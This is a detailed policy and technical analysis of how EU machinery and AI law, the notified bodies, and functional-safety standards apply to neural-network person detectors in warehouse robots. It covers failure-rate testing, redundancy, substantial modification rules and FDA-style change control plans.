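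The product codes start at 0102 because machinery, formerly the first item in Section A, is no longer listed there. A notified body for the robot will therefore need no AI code. Its country designates it under the Machinery Regulation, which sets general requirements for staff competence. An organisation with decades of experience in presses and saws could in principle be designated to assess a neural network without a separate check of its machine-learning expertise, unless its national authority requires one.

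Bodies that already assess Section A products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. In the meantime, they may assess high-risk AI if their existing designation covered certain independence and competence requirements. Under the related recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products start to apply. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A court would probably follow the article. If it followed the recital, a body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could not certify anything under the new rules.

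There is little evidence on how many bodies can assess a neural network. The legislators cite delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as another reason for the 2028 date. Medical devices are a discouraging precedent. In 2023 the EU had to extend the transition to its new device law, partly because notified bodies couldn't handle the work in time. Machinery could face a more sudden shortage of assessors. If the official guide or a court classifies frozen networks as self-evolving, every manufacturer with an embedded safety network will need a notified body under a requirement that applies from January 2027.

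### Paid by the manufacturer

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. An assessor known to be strict may lose clients, but one that approves dangerous products risks being sued and losing its designation and reputation. The best-known test of these incentives involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents.

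TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

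The Court of Justice held in her case in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or look through business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court left the conditions for damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other patients.

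PIP deceived its assessor, so the case is weak evidence of how well notified bodies assess honest manufacturers. It does show how weak an audit can be when the assessor looks only at what the client has prepared. A dishonest robot maker could document one set of training pictures and use another, or ship a cheaper network than the one it submitted. An assessor who bought a few robots on the open market and compared their software with the certified version would detect the substituted network. The EU's 2017 medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Under full quality assurance for machinery, the notified body may make unannounced visits but doesn't have to.

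### Two attempts to assess real systems

Even an independent assessor needs a workable method. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried one on an art installation that changes a film's plot according to the viewer's facial expression. They rebuilt the installation's emotion-recognition network and assessed it for reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a long questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

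The rebuilt network did not pass at first because its datasets contained too little information on race and age to test whether it worked equally well for different people. The researchers adapted the data and improved the network, and it met the criteria when they reassessed it. Since they were judging their own work, the pass is weak evidence of the system's quality. The failures they found are more informative, especially because technical testing revealed problems that a review of documents alone could have missed. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the exercise was useful for development but could not replace harmonised standards.

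*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines on paper how a manufacturer would qualify a neural network that inspects high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, for defects. A common rule gives the number of test items as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where R is the required detection rate and C is the desired confidence. With the typical values R = 99% and C = 95%, n rounds up to 299, and the network must not miss a defect in any of these items.

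Defective units should make up 25–50% of the whole test set. All 299 units must be defective to test detection, so the set needs roughly 600 to 1,200 units in total. A well-run factory may not have 299 defective heart valves, so engineers are allowed to create artificial defects. An assessor can check the arithmetic quickly, but will find it much harder to judge whether the artificial defects look enough like real ones. Assessors of person detectors face the same difficulty when staff act out accidents in a test hall.

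Zanon Diaz and colleagues assume that such inspection systems are high-risk, and acknowledge that this is an inference. The inference is doubtful because a camera in the factory is not a component of the heart valve. The sampling problem arises whether or not the systems are high-risk.

### Who decides how many misses are acceptable

A standard for person detectors might have to state how many people a detector may miss, and whether it can pass if it misses wheelchair users more often than others. Critics argue that these are political choices about who bears a risk, which private committees should not make. Ashton reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to replace the current system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission that could assess standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, also wants to keep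 political issues out of the committees, through an early check on draft laws and standardisation requests. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, calls for stronger representation of small companies.

Defenders of the system can reply that legislators could never write limits for hundreds of kinds of machine, and that manufacturers know what is achievable. Standards are also voluntary, and the Commission and member states can object to them.

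These checks sometimes work. In April, France pointed out that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk assessment, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical, but the regulation requires physical barriers. According to the European Commission, the expert group broadly agreed that the draft needed to change.

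France could make this objection because the legislators had written a definite requirement. The AI Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a committee could choose almost any miss rate, or leave the figure to each manufacturer, without clearly contradicting the law. The defence is therefore convincing for guards but much less so for neural networks. Standards are also less voluntary when following one is the only way to avoid paying for an outside assessor. The Commission would do better to set the tolerable miss rate, and say which groups need equal protection, in the AI requirements it has to write for machinery. The committees could then work out how to measure the miss rate.

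### The European Product Act

The European Product Act is the Commission's name for its planned revisions of the standardisation rules, the common 2008 framework behind EU product laws, and the market surveillance rules. In June the Commission still planned to revise all three in parallel, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. It presented the standardisation proposal on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The other two proposals do not appear to have been published by early December.

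*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) explains that the proposal would replace the 2012 standardisation regulation. EUbusiness lists the main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, make more use of specifications from outside the official system, and keep common specifications as a fallback. Standards written under EU law would be free to read, following recent judgments of the Court of Justice. The Commission expects the average time to produce a standard to fall from six years to four.

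Four years is still slow for AI. At that pace, the AI Act standards that the Commission first requested in 2023 would arrive in 2027. A more useful change for makers of learned components would let them use interim documents to support conformity while the committee finishes the full standard. The risk is that a company designs a detector around a draft that the committee later changes. Parliament and the Council must still agree to these changes to the rules.

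The Commission's consultation on the 2008 framework covered assessment bodies, reused and repaired products, and a digital product passport, which is a file of product information that people can open with a QR code. The passport could in theory contain a machine's technical file, but there were concerns at the April meeting about exposing sensitive project data. Market surveillance authorities would have access only where legislators explicitly gave it to them. Ashton thinks the Commission could also make common specifications a standard feature of product law.

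The European Commission told the machinery group that current market surveillance rules fail to keep non-compliant products out, put law-abiding European companies at a disadvantage and leave authorities short of resources. One idea is an EU-wide market surveillance authority. Orgalim supports this and wants it to check products made for businesses, which would include warehouse robots. But the main political pressure comes from online shopping. Ashton cites informal figures of 5.8 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2025, and a new authority would probably start with those.

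## Measuring whether a learned component is reliable enough

Safety engineers specify how reliable a protective device must be by limiting how often it may fail dangerously per hour of operation. This works well for relays and wiring. They can set the same limit for a neural network that detects people, but showing that the network meets it takes more testing than most manufacturers could do before the first sale. Manufacturers usually give the safety function to a simpler device instead, which works only if a simple device can recognise the danger.

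### Failure rates for parts that wear out

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system acting correctly, for example by cutting the motors when someone opens a guard. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it. ISO 13849-1 applies similar methods to machinery and grades safety functions from performance level a, the most lenient, to e. Each level is a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working, as when a relay welds shut and can no longer cut the motors. A relay that sticks open keeps the motors off, which is a safe failure.

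The manufacturer's risk assessment determines which level a function needs. Collaborative robots commonly need level d, according to Thumm, Frei and colleagues' *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026). At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure in an hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. Suppose the warehouse robot also needs level d.

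Engineers calculate the rate from component data. If a relay fails dangerously once every 100 years (876,000 hours) on average, its rate is about 1.1 failures per million hours, just too high for level d. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the standard's other inputs, which include the arrangement of channels, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests catch, and protection against failures with a common cause. Adding a second relay in series, with a self-test that detects when either one sticks, brings the function well within level d.

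This method suits relays because they fail for physical reasons, at similar rates from one unit to the next. A manufacturer can switch a batch of them millions of times in a few weeks and count the failures, since it is clear whether a contact opened. A controller can also find a broken wire by sending a test pulse through it.

Software doesn't wear out. A bug is a systematic failure, so the same conditions produce the same error in every copy. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 therefore sets a maximum failure probability for random hardware faults but relies on prescribed development methods to prevent systematic errors. Engineers write a specification, review the code against it and test each requirement.

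### A network that runs correctly and still misses someone

A neural network fits neither method. It can run exactly as built and still report that an aisle is empty when a packer is standing in it. A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the miss is systematic, like a bug. But a moving robot never captures quite the same image twice, so the misses seem random to the people in the warehouse.

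The methods for ordinary software start from a specification, such as a requirement that the motors stop within 300 milliseconds of a signal. They don't help much with a component that learns to recognize people in images, because nobody can write a complete specification of "person" in terms of pixels that covers someone crouching behind a pallet, someone half hidden by a carton and someone carrying a roll of carpet.

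ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on this problem, was adopted unchanged in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification. A tester who finds that a network has missed a person therefore has no written requirement to trace the error to. Fixing one error can also cause others. If engineers add pictures of crouching people and retrain the network, it may get worse at recognising people on ladders, so they can no longer rely on the earlier tests.

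### How much testing the person detector would need

Without a specification, the most direct evidence is a count of failures. Suppose the robots run for T hours without a dangerous miss. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the probability of this is e^(−λT), which equals 5% when λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. At any higher rate, a run with no misses would be less than 5% likely, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

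To bring this bound down to one in a million, the maker needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous running by one machine. The strict end of level d requires 3,420 machine-years. If the detector fails once during the test, the maker needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

A maker with 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would collect 3 million hours in nine months. But the maker would be testing an unproven safety function on the packers working around those robots. A more reliable detector would take even longer to test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same point about perception in cars, where accurately estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a large amount of data.

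Counting encounters with people is more practical than counting hours, because most hours in a warehouse aisle are uneventful. If the robot meets someone ten times an hour, one dangerous failure in a million hours is one in 10 million encounters. By the same rule, the maker needs about 30 million encounters without a miss to show this. If staff in a test hall walked in front of a robot every ten seconds, day and night, the test would take nine and a half years. Running recorded images through a network is much faster, but someone still has to collect 30 million encounters that differ from one another.

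Ordinary industrial sampling falls far short of this. Zanon Diaz and colleagues calculated a sample of 299 defective items for an inspection system, which is enough to support a miss rate of up to 1 in 100. For the robot, that rate would allow a miss every ten hours, 100,000 times the upper limit of level d.

The maker could argue that most misses are harmless, since the person is often out of the robot's path or steps aside. If only one miss in 100 would lead to a collision, the detector could be allowed to miss one encounter in 100,000, and 300,000 encounters without a miss would be enough. An assessor might object that this counts the same thing twice, because the risk assessment that set level d already considered how often people are near the robot and whether they can get away.

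### What the calculation assumes

The sums are simple, but they depend on independent trials, test conditions that match real use, and a model that does not change.

Images from one encounter are far from independent. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image out of five, and the robot takes ten images as it approaches. If the misses were independent, all ten images would fail in only about one encounter in 10 million, so a mediocre network would meet the target. But someone crouching behind a pallet looks much the same in all ten. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how to derive requirements for repeated detection, using the example of a network that reads signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis of the whole aircraft system requires that failures to confirm a sign occur in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The required detection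 probability for a single image follows from that limit, the number of images, and the number of detections needed to confirm a sign. Treating the robot's images as independent would require separate evidence.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train or test a network and the data it receives in service. TR 5469 gives everyday causes, such as different lighting, a change of season or a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical characteristics. A small change can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10 million in ordinary work clothes but one in 1,000 in the hooded coats that staff wear in a cold store. If 1% of encounters involve these coats, the average becomes about one miss in 100,000, which is about 100 times too many. A test with 30 million encounters and no hooded coats would not reveal this.

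Manufacturers can respond by restricting where the machine may operate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measured perception errors in ten sub-domains of a driving environment and barred the system from driving in two of them. In the other eight, the rate of misperceptions was still about 23%. The researchers multiplied this by the share of images that would show a safety-critical situation, assuming one such situation every 500 metres at 40 km/h. This gave 5.1 hazardous errors per 10,000 images, or about 18 an hour at ten images a second. They also assumed that every such error leads to a crash, so the real accident rate would be much lower, though still far above one in a million. For the robot, excluding the cold store would be cheaper than fixing the detector, if customers obey the restriction.

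Retraining produces a different network, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. Bayesian methods can reduce the new testing needed by combining new test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe, for instance from an earlier version of the same detector. *CUBICS* (2026) recommends such methods for driving because it is impractical to demonstrate rare catastrophic failures by distance driven alone. The danger is that the result may depend mostly on optimistic starting beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by calculating with the least favourable beliefs that still fit the evidence.

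Operating records can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs showing when a classifier was wrong, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The type of error matters because a person detector's false alarm stops the robot unnecessarily, while a miss can break someone's leg. The robot's maker should therefore record which kind of error occurred from the first day. This is hard because, once the robot has stopped, someone must work out whether it would have hit anybody.

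### A camera system measured against level d

Thumm and colleagues tried to get a learned system under the level d limit. Their network uses two cameras to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next ten images, or 0.4 seconds. The system then uses a technique called conformal prediction to draw a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to have contained the joint in 99.99% of a separate set of recordings. The robot arm carries out a movement only if it could still stop completely without touching any sphere. The median volume that the robot had to avoid was 7.6 times smaller than under a conventional model, which assumes that people may move at 2 metres a second in any direction.

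The researchers tested with recordings of a person who was not in the training data. They collected 436 cases in which a joint ended up outside its sphere, then replayed them in simulation with the person at random positions around the robot. In 265 billion placements, the robot hit the person four times after classifying the movement as safe. From this they calculated a bound of 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, with 99.999% confidence.

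The result is just inside level d, but it depends mostly on the simulation. The robot checks its path 900,000 times an hour, and the upper bound on prediction failures was 1.3% of checks, or 11,700 an hour. The bound on collisions falls below one in a million per hour only because, in the simulation, at most about one failed prediction in 12 billion led to a collision. That figure depends on the movements of a single test subject and on where the researchers placed the person, who was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. The 99.999% confidence applies to this artificial situation and is little evidence of how safe the robot would be in a busy packing hall. Thumm and colleagues call the bound necessary but not sufficient for level d, because the system has only one channel and no backup if its hardware fails.

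When the researchers sized the spheres from the network's own uncertainty estimates, without calibrating them on separate recordings, the bound rose to 0.016 failures per hour, or one every 62 hours. They also added a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It was excellent at distinguishing pictures of tigers from pictures of people, but it flagged the input as unfamiliar in only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. Such a monitor may be useful if the surroundings change a great deal, but it would be a poor defence against ordinary misses.

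### Giving the safety function to a simpler device

Manufacturers usually avoid having to prove so much about a network by using it for the complex tasks and making a simpler component responsible for safety. On the warehouse robot, this could be a laser scanner that measures distances around the robot and stops it when anything enters a protected zone. If the robot needs one second to stop and a person can move 2 metres in that time, the zone has to reach 2 metres beyond the robot's own stopping distance. Because the scanner doesn't have to recognise people, engineers can specify what it must do, test it, and calculate its failure rate as they would for a relay.

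TR 5469 describes several designs of this kind. In one, a monitor switches to a conventional backup when it detects a problem, even if the backup only turns off the power. In another, a supervisor restricts the network's commands to a safe range, for example by capping a robot's speed near corners. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for vehicles, in which a checker examines what the main system proposes and can hand over to a fallback. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) separates the learned model from the safety function most completely. The model shows operators how leaking gas is likely to spread, while an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function.

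Simple limits on a learned component reduce its performance. A scanner that stops the robot for any object will also stop it for a dropped glove. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which makes installing it pointless. The warehouse robot must also drive under shelving. While it does so, the scanner has to ignore the shelf legs, so it cannot protect anyone standing in the area it ignores.

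A simple monitor doesn't help when safety depends on understanding the scene. It can check a speed command against a fixed limit, but it can't check a report that no person is present without detecting people itself, because "person" and "no person" are both valid outputs. A scanner near the floor can detect the foot of a ladder but not the worker leaning from the top into the path of the load. It also can't detect that someone is holding the other end of a dangling cable. In cases like these, the maker can keep people away, accept a slower robot, or produce evidence that the network is reliable enough. Stopping must also be safe, which it is for a robot in an aisle but may not be for one that blocks a fire exit.

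### Two detectors and their shared mistakes

A robot could also use two learned detectors and stop if either detects a person. Suppose each misses one person in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. At ten encounters an hour, that is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which easily meets level d.

Suppose that 5% of misses have a common cause, such as glare that blinds both cameras or a posture missing from both sets of training pictures. Each detector misses in one of every 10,000 encounters, so both would fail together in five of every million, 500 times as often as if their misses were independent. A robot would have a dangerous failure about every 20,000 hours, a rate 50 times the upper limit of level d. A fleet of 100 would have one about every 200 hours.

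To meet the limit, fewer than about one in 1,000 of one detector's misses could have a cause that makes the other miss too. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would require about 3,000 misses by one detector, all caught by the other. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting them would take 30 million encounters, as many as testing a single excellent detector. Engineers can shorten the work by searching for situations in which one detector fails and then testing the other in them, but they would have to show that these situations are typical of the detector's failures in the warehouse.

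The standard remedy is diversity, and TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Different sensors probably help the most here, since glare that blinds a camera may not affect a laser or radar. Different training data may help less than it seems to, because pictures of people crouching behind pallets are rare in any dataset.

If a robot has two processors, one can still stop it when the other fails. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two parallel channels on inexpensive processors, built as a step towards level d. But if both processors run the same network on similar images, they will fail to detect the same person at the same moment. An assessor therefore needs separate evidence for the hardware and for the network's ability to recognise people.

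### What the technical standards ask for

Four documents deal directly with these problems, though none of them gives a manufacturer a finished test for a person detector.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Technical report, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements on the same subject | In development |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from vehicle functions that work as built but are not good enough | Standard, published in 2022 |
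| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First edition, December 2024 |

TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can assess it. The usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where it has no effect on safety functions. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. For the warehouse robot, the other levels would probably apply as follows:

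| Learned component | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Person detector that stops the robot itself | A1 |
| Network that checks the safety cameras for dirt and alerts staff | A2 |
| Person detector that slows the robot early, with a laser scanner to stop it | C |
| Planner that decides how often the robot enters busy aisles | C |
| Network on a separate computer that predicts battery wear | D |

The second scale has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods, such as special tests of the training data. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. A small detector with a narrow task has a reasonable chance of qualifying for Class II.

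A planner built on a general-purpose model looks more like Class III, for which TR 5469 offers no suitable set of requirements at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing safety concepts suffice for every class. The planner seems to belong at level C, because the report's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The maker could argue for level D by designing the scanner for a warehouse where somebody is always in the way, so that no plan could increase the demands on it. The maker would also need to ensure that the planner can't change the scanner's settings.

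TR 5469 lists four checks for testing: whether the data contain every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis, whether they cover the reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough examples, and whether the results stay stable under small changes. The size of a test database for human detection should follow from the target failure rate and the confidence required, which is the calculation that led to 30 million encounters. TR 5469 allows testers to include more of the rare but serious cases than occur in practice, which makes better use of each test, but it doesn't explain how a small company should collect so many.

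The original technical report is only informative, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part of TS 22440 as a document to use alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is the same as the original report's. Voting closed on 11 April 2026 on a committee draft of the part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the series is finished, a manufacturer and its assessor have to agree between themselves which methods are enough for Class II.

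Car makers are further ahead. ISO 26262, their main functional-safety standard, covers faults, and ISO 21448 adds cases where nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm is inadequate, such as a network that overlooks a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI. According to Salako and Muhammad, it gives guidance on building a convincing argument that an AI component is safe, which is close to what safety engineers call a safety case. The robot's maker could borrow the method, but these documents were written for road vehicles, and following them creates no legal presumption that its machine complies.

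### What "appropriate" accuracy means in law

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that deciding what counts as "appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act is largely a question of values rather than a technical one. Their opening example is an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is so rare, an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well on the general population. Likewise, a detector that never reports a person is 99.9% accurate if one image in 1,000 shows a person.

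The researchers identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate. For the robot, they look like this:

- The maker chooses what to measure, such as the share of all images it gets right or the share of people it finds.
- It decides how many unnecessary stops are worth one fewer miss.
- It selects the people, clothes and lighting in the test set.
- It sets the score at which the detector passes.

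The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines accuracy as the ability to perform the intended task, not as the statistical measure of the same name. The Act requires manufacturers to document their chosen measures and the accuracy for specific groups of people, but it sets no threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2, to prescribe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to the manufacturer. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis on procedure in the Act as a whole. Of the 87 requirements it extracted for high-risk systems, most concerned processes and documents, and only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI. This count does not show how much each requirement matters, but it suggests that a manufacturer could satisfy much of the law without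 improving its detector.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work because the uses of high-risk AI are too varied. That is convincing for the Act as a whole, because no single number could suit both a skin cancer app and an exam-marking system. It is much less convincing for one type of device with one job. Machinery engineers already have a threshold for functions that protect people, and it remains meaningful when a neural network performs the function.

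The better objection to level d is that it may be too strict. A full-time forklift driver would take about 500 years to work a million hours, and no human driver would go that long without overlooking someone. A robot that failed level d by a wide margin could still be safer than the driver it replaced, and a rule that kept it out of the warehouse would then lead to more deaths. This argument is strongest where a human driver is the only alternative, but where a laser scanner could do the job, the fair comparison is with the scanner.

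An hourly limit also doesn't show how the risk is divided among people. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user. A detector that missed one wheelchair user in 10,000 and nobody else would still meet the limit of one miss in 10 million encounters overall, but each encounter would be 1,000 times more dangerous for wheelchair users than the average suggests. If the Commission sets a miss rate for machinery, it should therefore set it per encounter and apply it to each group separately. Verifying this would be expensive, because the maker would need 30 million encounters with wheelchair users alone, so the case for a scanner that stops the machine for any object is even stronger for this group.

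## Updates, drift and monitoring after a product is sold

A certificate or test result describes one version of a product in the conditions its maker tested. The warehouse robot may stay in use for ten years, and in that time it can move away from what the assessor saw in four ways:

1. The maker retrains the person detector on new pictures and sends the result to every robot.
2. A robot keeps learning in service, for example by adjusting its detector to the lighting in one building.
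3. The surroundings change while the network stays the same, as when the warehouse opens a cold store and staff start wearing hooded coats.
4. A supplier changes a model that runs on its own servers, so the planner behaves differently although nobody has touched the robot.

EU law has tests for retraining and for learning in use, but not for changes in a product's surroundings, because in that case nobody has modified the product. It is unclear whether a supplier who changes a remote model has also modified the robot that uses it.

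### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already on the market is a substantial modification only if it meets all three conditions that the European Parliament and Council set:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs guards or protective devices that require altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or mechanically strong.

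Anyone who makes such a change has to reassess the machine as its manufacturer. The definition covers digital changes, but its last condition was plainly written for hardware. If the maker retrains the detector and the new network is worse at recognising people on ladders, the risk goes up. But the obvious remedy is to retrain again or go back to the old version, and neither adds a guard. An update that makes the robot more dangerous may therefore not count as a substantial modification.

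The maker must still immediately correct, withdraw or recall robots it has sold if it has reason to believe they do not comply. Robots it sells after the update must comply in their new form, and if a notified body certified the old detector, the updated robots no longer match the certified type. But the definition doesn't clearly require a new assessment before the update goes out to robots already in use, which is when a check would help most.

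The AI Act's test is broader because nobody has to show that the product needs a new guard. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The Act's *Recital 128* (2024) gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, but according to the Commission's general guide to product law, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

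Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. A frozen network that the maker retrains every few months doesn't fit that wording, but it gets similar treatment because the definition of a substantial change excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

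Machinery law is stricter about learning during use. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and the machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. A person detector that adapts to local lighting would comply only if its maker could show that no adaptation would make it miss people dangerously often.

| Change | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
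|---|---|---|
| Maker retrains the model | New assessment if unforeseen, riskier and in need of new protective measures | New assessment if unplanned and compliance or purpose is affected |
| Product learns in use | Forbidden where it could create a hazard | No new assessment if determined and assessed in advance |
| Surroundings change | No modification, but the maker must correct a machine that no longer complies | No modification, but the provider must monitor performance |
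| Supplier changes a remote model | Unclear whether anyone has modified the machine | Depends on what the first assessment covered |

The right-hand column does not apply directly to machinery, which the European Union moved out of that part of the Act in July. It also left Article 43(4) off the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over by August 2028. A child's ride-on car with learned braking could therefore need a new assessment after a bad update, while a half-tonne robot would not. The Commission could narrow this gap by requiring manufacturers to retest safety networks before each release.

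Both laws reward planning, so it matters how vague a plan can be. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A maker could write "we will retrain the network regularly" and call every later version foreseen. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuned models, explains why that is not enough. It treats the accuracy declared for a retrained system as a property of the training recipe, because measuring one trained version does not establish the accuracy of the next. An assessor who accepts this would ask the maker to train several detectors by the same recipe and report how much their miss rates differ.

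### How an advance change plan works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed answer. Its predetermined change control plan is a document that a manufacturer submits together with a new device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. If the robot's maker had to write one for its detector, it might look like this:

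1. **Permitted changes.** The maker may retrain the network on new warehouse pictures. It may not change the cameras, the network's architecture or its job.
2. **Test protocol.** The plan states how the maker will collect and label pictures, retrain the network and test it on recordings that the engineers have not used in training.
3. **Acceptance limits.** The new version must stay under a fixed miss rate overall and for each important group, such as people crouching, people on ladders and wheelchair users.
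4. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out what each change could improve or damage, how the changes might interact, and how it will control the risks, for instance by updating ten robots before the other thousand.

The FDA counts the limits as part of the protocol, so its own plans have three parts. If a new version misses a limit, the FDA recommends in nonbinding guidance that the manufacturer record the failure and leave the old version in place.

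*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The developers made the update under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. They used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and testing sets. The new version had to meet the same overall thresholds as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). The developers also compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse.

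That last comparison can miss losses that build up over several updates, because "no worse" in such a test normally means no worse by more than a small margin. If the margin is half a percentage point for each group, ten updates could each pass and together lose five points for some group. The fixed overall limits might not reveal this if the group is small. Manufacturers can prevent it by also comparing every version with the original.

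The test data need protection too. The robot's maker would have to record 30 million encounters only once, because it could replay them through each new network. But engineers who see the results every few months will gradually tune the network to those recordings. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA asks for sequestered test data, which developers can't see. It also notes that the agency's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that judge other models' output, although manufacturers may use such judges to choose which update to release.

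A plan also covers only the changes it names. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that manufacturers can't use a plan to let a device learn freely on its own, give it a new purpose or swap its model at will. A plan works well for retraining a small detector but not for replacing a general-purpose model with its successor, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance what the successor will do differently. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified devices, which at least doesn't require predicting the change.

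Most manufacturers don't use these plans yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024. Of the 28, 15 were radiology devices and 17 came from US companies. The count predates the final guidance of August 2025, so the share may have risen since.

The quality of the plans is harder to judge, and no published study appears to compare it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on public summaries. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that companies use these summaries to describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how they will inform users. Such a summary could show whether a plan has limits, but probably not whether the test set contained enough difficult cases.

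### Whether reassessment delays safety fixes

Manufacturers object that having every update reassessed would delay safety fixes. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, similarly warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

Delaying an update can be dangerous. Suppose the maker discovers that its detector often misses people in hooded coats and has a better network ready within a week. If a notified body needs three months to approve the new network, people in the cold store spend those months near robots with a known defect.

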